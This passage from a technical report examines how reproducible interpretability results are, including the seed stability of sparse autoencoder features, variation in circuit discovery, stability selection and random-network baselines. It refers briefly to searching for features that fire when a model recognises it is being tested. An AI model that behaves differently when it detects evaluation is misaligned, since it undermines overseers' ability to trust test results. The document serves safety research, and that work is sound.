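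The 30% and 75% figures both estimate the chance that a feature has a match in one other run, so the number of runs does not explain the gap between them. One-to-one pairing also explains little of the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one, the sets of features matched before and after the switch had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

The requirement that encoder directions also match probably matters more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applied both rules to ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. Just under 10% of features had a match by decoder direction alone, but fewer than 2% passed the stricter rule. The Llama dictionaries were also eight times as large as those for GPT-2 and came from a different model and kind of layer. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, we can't tell how much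 each difference contributes.

Reappearance rates can differ widely even for one model, because they depend on the training method as much as on the model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M and matched decoder directions at 0.7. Their dictionaries were half as large, and they trained them on a billion tokens. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features had a match in both of two other runs. Among features that matched in both other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both rose with longer training, from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

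Gerasimov and colleagues varied only the starting weights and used the same data in the same order for every run. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also kept the data and its order fixed across runs. A shared order probably makes runs easier to match, so the rate of 0.75 may be too high for runs that also shuffle the data. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) used the seed to change both the starting weights and the training samples, and reported that training was robust, based on only two seeds.

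### What a few seeds can show

Most teams will not train 96 dictionaries. If a feature's true reappearance rate is p, it will reappear in all of n repeat runs with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

p_low = 0.05^(1/n)

By the same reasoning, if the feature reappears in none of the n runs, its rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence.

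| Repeat runs | Lower bound if all match | Upper bound if none match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The feature is in the original run by definition, so that run doesn't count as evidence that the feature reappears. Showing that a feature reappears at least 95% of the time therefore takes 60 dictionaries, the original and 59 repeats, with a match in every repeat. A feature that is matched in five out of five repeats could still be missing from almost half of all runs.

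The bounds apply to a feature that the developers chose before seeing the repeats. If they check all twelve features and report those that reappeared in all five repeats, the bound must account for twelve comparisons. The Bonferroni correction lowers it to (0.05/12)^(1/5), or 0.33. Even if all twelve had a true reappearance rate of only 0.5, there would be about a 32% chance that at least one reappeared in all five repeats, assuming the features reappear independently.

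To identify stable features with less computation, Lim and colleagues measured six properties of each feature in a single dictionary and trained a simple classifier to predict which features would reappear. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking by activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

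Fitting the classifier still requires training several dictionaries, but it can then be used on other models. A classifier fitted on Pythia 70M scored 77% on GPT-2 small when the researchers rescaled the six measurements for the new model, but only 41%, worse than guessing, without rescaling. Such predictions could help a team decide which nominated features most need repeat runs.

### Noise, or different axes for the same space

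A feature that does not reappear may be noise from the starting weights, or it may be one of many equally good ways to describe something that every run finds.

In an invented three-dimensional example, one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so each can describe every point the other can.

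Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability is of this kind. The decoder directions of unstable features filled fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and the unstable features' dimensions were similar from run to run. A subspace calculated from one run's unstable features also accounted well for those of other runs.

They checked that this mechanism can produce instability by building artificial data with known features. In 32 dimensions, 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane better than chance.

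The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this test may suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues measured dimension by effective rank, which was 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions for unstable features (roughly 450 to 500 dimensions) and about 80% for stable features. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the variation in randomly directed features, so some agreement between runs is expected by chance. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

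Independent work gives a reason to expect such subspaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts vary continuously and form curved surfaces in activation space. An SAE can represent such a surface with a group of features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a small patch, so a single feature represents only part of the concept.

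The subspace explanation also raises a doubt about stable features. In a crowded region of the dictionary, a new run might contain a direction within the 0.7 threshold that isn't the same feature. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features were active. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with a median of at most 0.03 for the next-best candidates. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matches therefore seem to be real, but this result does not explain why other features fail to match.

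### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

Removing the randomness makes runs agree more, but it provides no evidence about the features. An archetypal SAE builds every feature from a fixed set of typical data points, and an earlier study found it more stable than an ordinary SAE. Brzozowski and Chung found that the archetypal runs all started from the same decoder directions. Giving ordinary SAEs this shared start reduced the average cosine distance between runs on an image model from 0.433 to 0.068, well below the archetypal version's 0.243. With random starts, the archetypal runs converged about half as fast as ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung recommend tracking the distance between runs throughout training, because if runs start far apart and come together, the data are determining the result.

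*Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, ties each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction, which removes some of the freedom that lets runs diverge. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained this way from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training than those of standard SAEs.

Another approach, weight regularization, penalizes large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, this raised the strictly shared portion of live features from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features died, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentages suggest, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The paper did not test a smaller dictionary trained without the penalty, but suggests that it would learn similar features.

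The success rate for steering, as judged by a language model, rose from 6.3% with the ordinary dictionary to 13.0% with the regularized one. These rates include only features for which the automatic pipeline produced a valid description. It did so for all 300 features in the ordinary dictionary but for only 185 of 300 in the regularized one. If the other 115 counted as failures, the regularized dictionary's rate would be 8.0%.

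Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. Compared with a standard SAE, the new one had far fewer unstable features and explained about as much variance. Its automatic descriptions scored slightly better, but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information. Some features became less stable during the final training, so the less stable directions may help with reconstruction. Pooling also discards features that only a few runs find, which is a clear drawback for safety work.

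More training data also helps, even after the usual measures of quality stop improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction with 5 million tokens was close to the reference, but only 2% of features matched a reference feature under the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. These figures compare amounts of data rather than seeds, and two runs on 500 million tokens might also find many different features.

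Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a smaller sample will eventually give the same features as the full data under two conditions. Training has to approach the best possible solution, and all the best solutions have to contain the same features. Statisticians call the second condition identifiability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it for SAEs as a guarantee that independent runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary. If several dictionaries fit equally well, more data will not make the runs agree, which may be why the unstable share levelled off at 8%.

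### Stable features that mislead and unstable ones that matter

Changing the seed leaves the model, data and training objective unchanged, so it cannot reveal errors that they cause. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which some true features tended to occur together. The SAEs mixed part of one true feature into the directions they learned for the others. Because the correlation in the data causes this error, training with another seed is likely to repeat it. Similarly, a pipeline that describes the same feature in five dictionaries can make the same mistake in every description.

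Stability is also weak evidence that a feature is relevant to the behaviour being explained. In the main GPT-2 setting, about 8,500 features (52% of the dictionary) were stable, and most of them are unrelated to any given behaviour. Stability does provide some evidence that a feature reflects what the model learned, since almost no features were stable when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a network with random weights.

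Unstable features can reflect real structure. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data that contained 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. An SAE with more features than the data can represent the same true features in several ways, so runs can differ. Part of the gap also arises because the 0.95 covers only the best 80 matches, while the 0.77 covers all 160 learned features.

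In real models, Paulo and Belrose found that some features had accurate descriptions even though they had no counterpart in another dictionary. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active, although the feature's cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only about 0.1.

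That feature is highly specific, and rare features tend to be less stable. In TopK dictionaries on Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between matched features in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common. This limits what the masking tests can show about safety, because they measured average performance on ordinary web text, where a feature active only when a model recognises a test would hardly affect the result. Discarding unstable features could therefore remove some of the features the developers are looking for.

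### Checking whether matched features have the same effect

Like the held-out retest, a repeat run should test a feature's effect on the model as well as look for a similar direction. Li (2026) did this for two vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed a feature and, separately, its match from another seed's dictionary, then compared how each removal changed the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

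Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. When Li shuffled the matches, none passed. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7.

A formula for the difference at the layer where the features act shows why similar directions are not enough. Relative to the squared size of the first feature's contribution, the squared difference is

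1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the features are equally strong and both cosines are 0.9, the result is 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25. Li added a rule based on this formula after seeing the main results, and it predicted the wrong outcome for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting. The rule would be a useful first check because it takes little compute, with no further runs through the later layers.

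Li also tried to replace a feature with a combination of features from the other dictionary. For features without a close match, even a weighted sum over the whole second dictionary passed for at most 11 pairs in any setting. Such combinations might be expected to work if unstable features were only different axes for the same space, but two dictionaries can span similar spaces and still have features that activate on different inputs. The developers may therefore be unable to reproduce the effect of an unstable nominated feature in a second dictionary, even if both dictionaries describe the same underlying structure.

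## Repeating the search on different data and settings

The developers can also keep the model and its dictionary fixed and repeat only the search, with different prompts or settings. Most of the evidence on how much these choices affect the results comes from studies of circuits. A circuit search scores the model's own connections, so its results do not depend on how an SAE's training turned out.

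### From scores to a circuit

As described earlier, Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as estimation from a sample of prompts. In its simplest form, the search averages each connection's scores and keeps every connection whose average exceeds a cut-off:

ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′)

C = { e : |ŝ(e)| > t }

Here s is the attribution score, n is the number of prompts, t the cut-off and C the circuit.

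The standard error of ŝ(e) is the standard deviation of the scores across prompts, divided by √n. Suppose a connection's true mean score is 5% above the cut-off and the search uses 100 prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, as it often was for exact scores in GPT-2 small, the search will miss the connection about 17% of the time. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this rises to about 32%, and slope-based scores often varied even more than that. The more connections lie close to the cut-off, the more the circuit will change from one sample of prompts to the next.

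### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits behind three behaviours in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The first behaviour, Greater-Than, is the year task described earlier. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to name the recipient in a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In subject-verb agreement, it has to choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun.

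Méloux and colleagues searched with EAP-IG, which estimates each score from slopes measured at several points between the altered prompt and the clean one. They ran it on 100 bootstrap datasets, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
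| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
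| Mean | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that sampling noise changes the individual connections, while the general mechanism is more stable when the prompts change. The column means are not quite comparable because the agreement task had no paraphrases. On the five combinations that all three columns share, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap between bootstrap and new data is even wider.

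This gap is odd. Averages from two bootstrap datasets differ by about as much as averages from two fresh datasets of the same size, which is why statisticians use the bootstrap. This holds even though a bootstrap dataset repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the original ones. If the new datasets had been comparable to the original, the two columns should have been similar.

The circuits' error rates suggest that the datasets were not comparable. Méloux and colleagues define circuit error as the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. For IOI on Llama 3.2 1B, the average error was 66% for bootstrap datasets and 15% for new ones. The same method had an error of 65% without any resampling, so the bootstrap did not cause the high error. The original data probably differed from the new data in size or content. If so, the contrast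 between 0.56 and 0.79 does not isolate the effect of sampling noise.

The Jaccard index is also coarse for small circuits. If two circuits have m connections each and differ in one, their index is (m − 1)/(m + 1). That is 0.50 for three connections, 0.71 for six, 0.82 for ten and 0.92 for 25. Across settings on the instruction-trained Llama, the IOI circuits had 3 to 12 connections and the circuits for the other tasks had 10 to 33. Two six-connection circuits that differ in one connection would fall below the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

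Under most settings, the search found an agreement circuit of a single connection in GPT-2 small. The circuit's perfect score of 1.00 therefore means only that the search kept choosing the same connection. Excluding this score, the bootstrap mean is 0.50.

Coarseness does not explain all of the instability. The Greater-Than circuit for the instruction-trained Llama had 16 connections under the default settings, and two circuits of that size with an index of 0.33 share only eight. The overlap is still far above chance. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small had about 20 connections out of 32,491, so two random circuits would share 0.01 connections on average. An index of 0.67 means that the real ones shared about 16.

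### Circuits from changed settings

Changing the settings can alter a circuit more than changing the data. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of the search on the same data for the instruction-trained Llama. On Greater-Than, one configuration summed the scores over prompts and replaced activations with their mean. Another took the median score and replaced activations with those from the altered prompt. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared three, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. On IOI, two circuits with six and nine connections shared one, for an index of 0.071.

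A difference in size alone limits how high the index can be. For circuits of 10 and 28 connections, the maximum is 0.36, reached when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. But the two Greater-Than circuits differed in more than size, since seven of the ten connections in the smaller circuit were absent from the larger one.

The two Greater-Than circuits had error rates of 20% and 19%, so error rate is no reason to prefer either. The IOI circuits each disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Since neither reproduces the model's behavior, their lack of overlap is weak evidence about how the model does the task.

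Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, which gave 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and the most common connection appeared in 92% of the circuits. The search therefore narrows the possibilities greatly, even though it doesn't always find the same circuit.

Replacing an activation with its mean and replacing it with the value from an altered prompt are different interventions, and a connection can matter under one but not the other. Testing more prompts will not remove this disagreement. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the input instead of altering the prompt, the circuit they found changed with the amount of noise. A developer who reports a circuit or a list of features therefore has to say which intervention produced it.

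### Reducing the noise in the scores

Some of the variation between circuits comes from the approximate scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify a flaw in how EAP-IG computes them. EAP-IG moves the input from the altered prompt to the clean one in K steps. It averages the slope of the output with respect to an activation a, then multiplies this average by the activation's total change:

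EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) Σₖ slopeₖ

Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change in that step:

CEAP score = Σₖ slopeₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

They give an example with two connections that can be followed in three steps. The activation of connection A rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the slope is 1, 0 and 1. It therefore changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, and this is its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 1.11. The activation of connection B rises by 1 in each step with a slope of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1, and both methods give it a score of 1. EAP-IG ranks A above B even though B has the larger effect. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times as large, which does not affect the order.)

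Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts, without replacement, from about 10,000 prompts for each task. They ran both methods on the three tasks above in two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, separately for each sentence template. The CEAP circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did. CEAP did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better, so its advantage is stability. The experiments did not include the Llama models, where Méloux and colleagues had found most of the instability.

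Wu and colleagues kept templates separate because they found that models use different circuits for different templates. They computed a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no connections with circuits from the other.

A circuit found on one template can even make the wrong answer more likely than the right one on another. On a prompt that began "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 12 percentage points higher than the wrong form. With the circuit found on that prompt, the gap was 7 points. With a circuit from a prompt about senators who like to watch television, the wrong form was 22 points more likely than the correct one.

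This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. The difference may be because they averaged scores over whole datasets. An average over many templates can change little when the wording changes, even if it describes no single prompt well. In the invented search, 100 prompts from one type of safety test might yield features that matter only for that type. Resampling those prompts would not show this, so the developers would need to repeat the search on other types of test.

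Wu and colleagues describe one kind of variation as largely benign, but they do not mean the variation between resampled circuits. They mean that a single circuit can match the model well on one prompt and seemingly very badly on another. The usual measure is

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's change in output) / (model's change in output)|

where each change is the difference between the altered and the clean prompt. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values came mostly from prompts where the model's own change was close to zero. Such a value is a poor reason to reject a circuit, but it has no bearing on whether another sample would have produced the same one.

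### Different circuits with the same effect

If a model has two routes for the same information, a search may keep either one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that much of the variation between circuits arises this way. They studied a copying task in which the model reads a sequence of unrelated words, then sees the beginning of the sequence again and has to produce the word that followed it the first time. Their search method, ACDC, removes a connection whenever doing so changes the model's output by less than a set amount. When two connections are interchangeable, ACDC can remove one but then has to keep the other, and which one it keeps can depend on a small difference in the data.

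Makou and colleagues grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits in total. The average overlap between circuits from the same band fell from 0.795 in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 0.385 in the largest, with 1.4 billion. The circuits had 400 to 3,600 connections, so coarseness cannot explain the low values. The average overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower than between circuits from the same band.

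Yet the circuits worked about equally well. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on data from another draw of the same band, its accuracy was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own draw. In the largest model, this held even though only 21–27% of connections recurred in all three searches.

Makou and colleagues also examined the connections shared by circuits from different conditions. In the largest model, connections present in all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. In the four larger models, connections present in at least three conditions recovered at least 99%. Keeping only the connections found in every run can therefore discard some that the behaviour needs, because circuits from different runs can contain different connections that substitute for each other. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections found in most runs.

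A test might find no difference because it is insensitive. To check this, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules and confirmed by direct intervention that six of them used different components for each rule. The same procedure detected the difference in those models. On the copying task, it could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model.

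The circuits were not fully interchangeable between bands. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. They did not test whether circuits differ at the level of individual token positions or of features inside a component, so their result may not carry over to SAE features. Li's failed attempts to replace one feature with a combination of others are also a reason for caution.

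The argument also does not account for all of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found. Two circuits can be equally good explanations only if both reproduce the behaviour, and many of the Llama circuits for IOI did not. Makou and colleagues found a similar weakness in EAP-IG. In the larger models, its circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Part of the variation in the EAP-IG results may come from circuits that leave out most of the mechanism.

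If two searches name different features, the developers can tell these cases apart by suppressing each list of features on prompts from the other search. If suppressing one list removes the remark as often as suppressing the other, they have evidence that each list affects the behaviour, but not that either is the only one that does. If suppressing a list doesn't remove the remark on the other search's prompts, that list may reflect noise or a mechanism specific to the prompts used to find it.

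The swap has to test exactly what the search selected. Makou and colleagues tested the connections shared by all conditions in two ways. When they kept only those connections, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When they also kept every other connection leaving the same components, accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. The increase came from connections outside the circuit, so the second test overstated how well the circuit itself performed.

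### Keeping the features that recur

Repetition can also be part of the search. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a procedure that works with almost any method of selecting variables:

1. Draw half of the data at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on this half.
3. Repeat with new halves, about 100 times.
4. Keep every variable that the method selected in at least a share π of the halves.

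If there are p candidates and each run selects q of them on average, the expected number V of false selections satisfies

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With 1,000 candidates, 20 selections per run and π = 0.9, the bound is 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. The final list should therefore contain an average of at most 0.5 false selections, however long it is.

The argument for the bound uses pairs of halves that share no data. A variable selected in at least 90% of halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of these pairs. An irrelevant variable has at most a 20/1,000 = 0.02 chance of being selected in any one half, and so at most a 0.02² = 0.0004 chance of being selected in both. The probability that it is selected in both halves of at least 80% of pairs is therefore at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005. Over 1,000 candidates, this adds up to an expected total of at most 0.5 irrelevant variables.

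Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on data about vitamin production in a bacterium, with 4,088 genes and only 115 samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so that selecting any other gene would be a known error. The lasso, a standard regression method, selected 14 shuffled genes when they tuned it for prediction. With stability selection, the four highest-ranked genes were all unshuffled. When they also varied the lasso's penalties at random, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

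For the invented search, with 2,000 candidates and 12 selections per run, the bound at π = 0.9 is 144/(0.8 × 2,000) = 0.09 false selections. The developers would not need to rerun the model, because they already know on which prompts each feature removed the remark. But each run uses only 50 prompts, so its scores are noisier. To be selected in 90% of the halves, a feature would have to remove the remark on about 42 of the original 100 prompts, compared with 38 or 39 under the Bonferroni correction. Lowering π to 0.6 would reduce this to about 37 prompts but raise the bound to 0.36 false selections.

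The bound depends on two assumptions. The first, which is easy to accept, is that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing. The second is that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning that none is more likely to be selected than another. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the second assumption is stronger than one would wish, although the bound worked well in their tests on real data.

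SAE features are unlikely to be exchangeable, since they differ greatly in size and in how often they are active. Suppose 100 of the irrelevant features have much noisier scores than the rest and fill all 12 places in every run. Each then has a 12% chance of being selected in a half, instead of 0.6%. The same calculation then gives an upper bound of 1.8 false selections, 20 times the original bound.

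A later version, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), splits the data into complementary halves, and its bounds do not need these assumptions. It limits the number of selected variables that the underlying selection method would rarely choose, which *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out is a different error rate from the number of false selections. For example, suppressing a feature might remove the remark in every half simply because it garbles the model's answer. The later bound would not count that feature as an error, because its selection probability would be high.

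Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply a similar idea to circuits. They delete each input with some probability p_del, run a circuit search on the remaining inputs and repeat this many times. A component enters the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it, and stays out if more than τ of the runs reject it. Otherwise, the method abstains. In return, they guarantee that the decisions it does make will survive any r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where r is the largest whole number that does not exceed

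log(1.5 − τ) / log(p_del)

For τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, this gives r = 5. The chance that a run leaves out all five affected inputs is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the edits can change a component's share of the vote by at most 0.41. A component with more than 95% of the vote would still have a majority. However, each run uses only about a tenth of the data. If each run kept half of the inputs, the formula would give r = 0, which wouldn't protect against even one edit.

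Anani and colleagues report that the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections in GPT-2 small, with the same or higher accuracy. But five edits are a much smaller change than a new sample of prompts, and a stable circuit can still be wrong. If every prompt in the dataset has the same misleading cue, each run may select the components that respond to it.

### Rankings that more sampling can settle

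Some explanations vary only because a program estimates them by random sampling. The main examples are Shapley values and LIME, which explain a prediction by scoring the model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's age and savings. Developers can draw more samples until the ranking of the inputs is clear. Papers on these methods call the inputs "features", but they are not features inside a network.

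A Shapley value measures how much the prediction changes, on average, when the model learns the value of one input in addition to a random subset of the others:

φⱼ = average of [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's prediction given only the inputs in S. The average gives every subset size equal weight. With 20 inputs, each input has 524,288 possible subsets of the other 19, so programs usually sample a few hundred or a few thousand. LIME instead makes random changes to the inputs of the case being explained and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

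Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide tests for whether such a ranking would survive further sampling. To verify the top input, their test compares it with every other input, allowing for the fact that the data determined which one came first. If the runner-up is the closest rival, the test at level α reduces to

(φ̂₁ − φ̂₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ≥ z

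where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. For instance, scores of 0.30 and 0.24 with standard errors of 0.02 give 2.12, so the top input passes. With a runner-up at 0.25, the result is 1.77 and it fails.

The test needs no correction for the number of inputs. The top input has to beat each of the others, so if one of them is truly more important, a false claim requires an error in the comparison between those two.

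To verify an order, the procedure tests the top input against all the others, the next against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. The ranks verified up to that point are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. A separate procedure verifies the set of the K most important inputs without ordering them. K has to be fixed in advance, and each input in the set has to test as more important than every input outside it.

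Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks trained on five public datasets. They picked 30 cases from each dataset, computed the Shapley values 50 times per case, and treated the most common ranking as the true one. The error rate did not exceed α in any of the 60 settings they tried. On the German Credit data, their procedure tended to verify more ranks than an earlier method that corrects for all pairwise comparisons.

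On the German Credit data, with 20 inputs and α = 0.05, the procedure could not confirm even the top-ranked input in over a quarter of cases. In those cases, a user who saw only one run would have received a complete ranking with no sign that first place was uncertain. Across all cases, the median number of verified ranks was one at α = 0.05 and two at α = 0.2.

When a test fails, simply adding samples and testing again would raise the false-alarm rate, so Goldwasser and Hooker offer two valid ways to continue. One uses a sequential test that allows a check after any number of samples. The other discards the scores of the two inputs that the test could not separate and estimates both again with a larger sample, of size

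n′ = (z / (φ̂₁ − φ̂₂))² × (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of single samples. In the failed example above, suppose the scores came from 100 samples each, so that s₁ and s₂ are 0.2. About 123 new samples per input should then be enough. With a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.05, it would take about 3,070, and no number of samples can order two inputs that are truly tied.

Both methods kept their errors within the limit whenever they finished. The sequential test was more conservative and usually failed to verify the order of the top five inputs within its budget. For LIME, which selects inputs one after another, Goldwasser and Hooker added a Bonferroni correction. The largest error rate was 8%, at α = 0.2. However, the procedure could not verify a top five on two of the five datasets.

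These guarantees assume that the scores are unbiased, independent and roughly normal, with known variances. They also cover only the randomness of the calculation. A verified ranking is the one the method would give with unlimited sampling for that model and that case. It still depends on choices such as how the program fills in the inputs withheld from the model, and retraining the model could change it.

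By the same calculation, if the true rates of the twelfth and thirteenth nominated features in the invented search were 31% and 30%, the developers would need about 16,300 prompts for each feature to confirm their order, assuming separate prompts for the two. For most purposes, the developers could report that the search did not distinguish between the two features.

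## Comparison with random networks, random dictionaries and random features

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study. Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found places in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations.

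A study in genetics found a problem that no such correction would have detected. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) compared 47 published lists of genes whose activity predicted how patients fared with random lists of the same length. Of the 47, 28 did not predict outcomes significantly better than the random lists. More than 90% of random lists with over 100 genes were significant predictors, largely because so many genes track how fast a tumour's cells divide. The published lists' ability to predict outcomes therefore gave no reason to think that their particular genes were special.

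A nominated feature can recur in every run and keep its effect on new prompts, yet still do no better than something the developers picked at random. To check for this, they need a null baseline, and what they randomise determines which hypothesis they are testing.

| What the researcher randomises | Hypothesis under test | What a clear difference supports |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Any network of this design would give the same result on this text | Training the network produced the structure |
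| Part of the dictionary | Random directions or activation patterns would score as well as learned ones | Training the SAE mattered for the score |
| The labels on the prompts | Activations are unrelated to the labels | The feature carries some information about the label |
| The choice of features | Other features in the dictionary would have the same effect | The nominated feature matters more than others like it |

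### Networks with random weights

BERT is an early language model from Google. *The Dead Salmons* describes an experiment that ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, predicted whether the review was positive better than guessing.

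The probe's result may be statistically sound, because even a random network produces different activations for different words, such as "awful" and "wonderful". It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes running the same analysis on m networks with random weights and counting the number b that do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

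p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of finishing in place b + 1 or better would be (b + 1)/(m + 1), which is the p-value. Without the 1 added to b, a network that beat every random one would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

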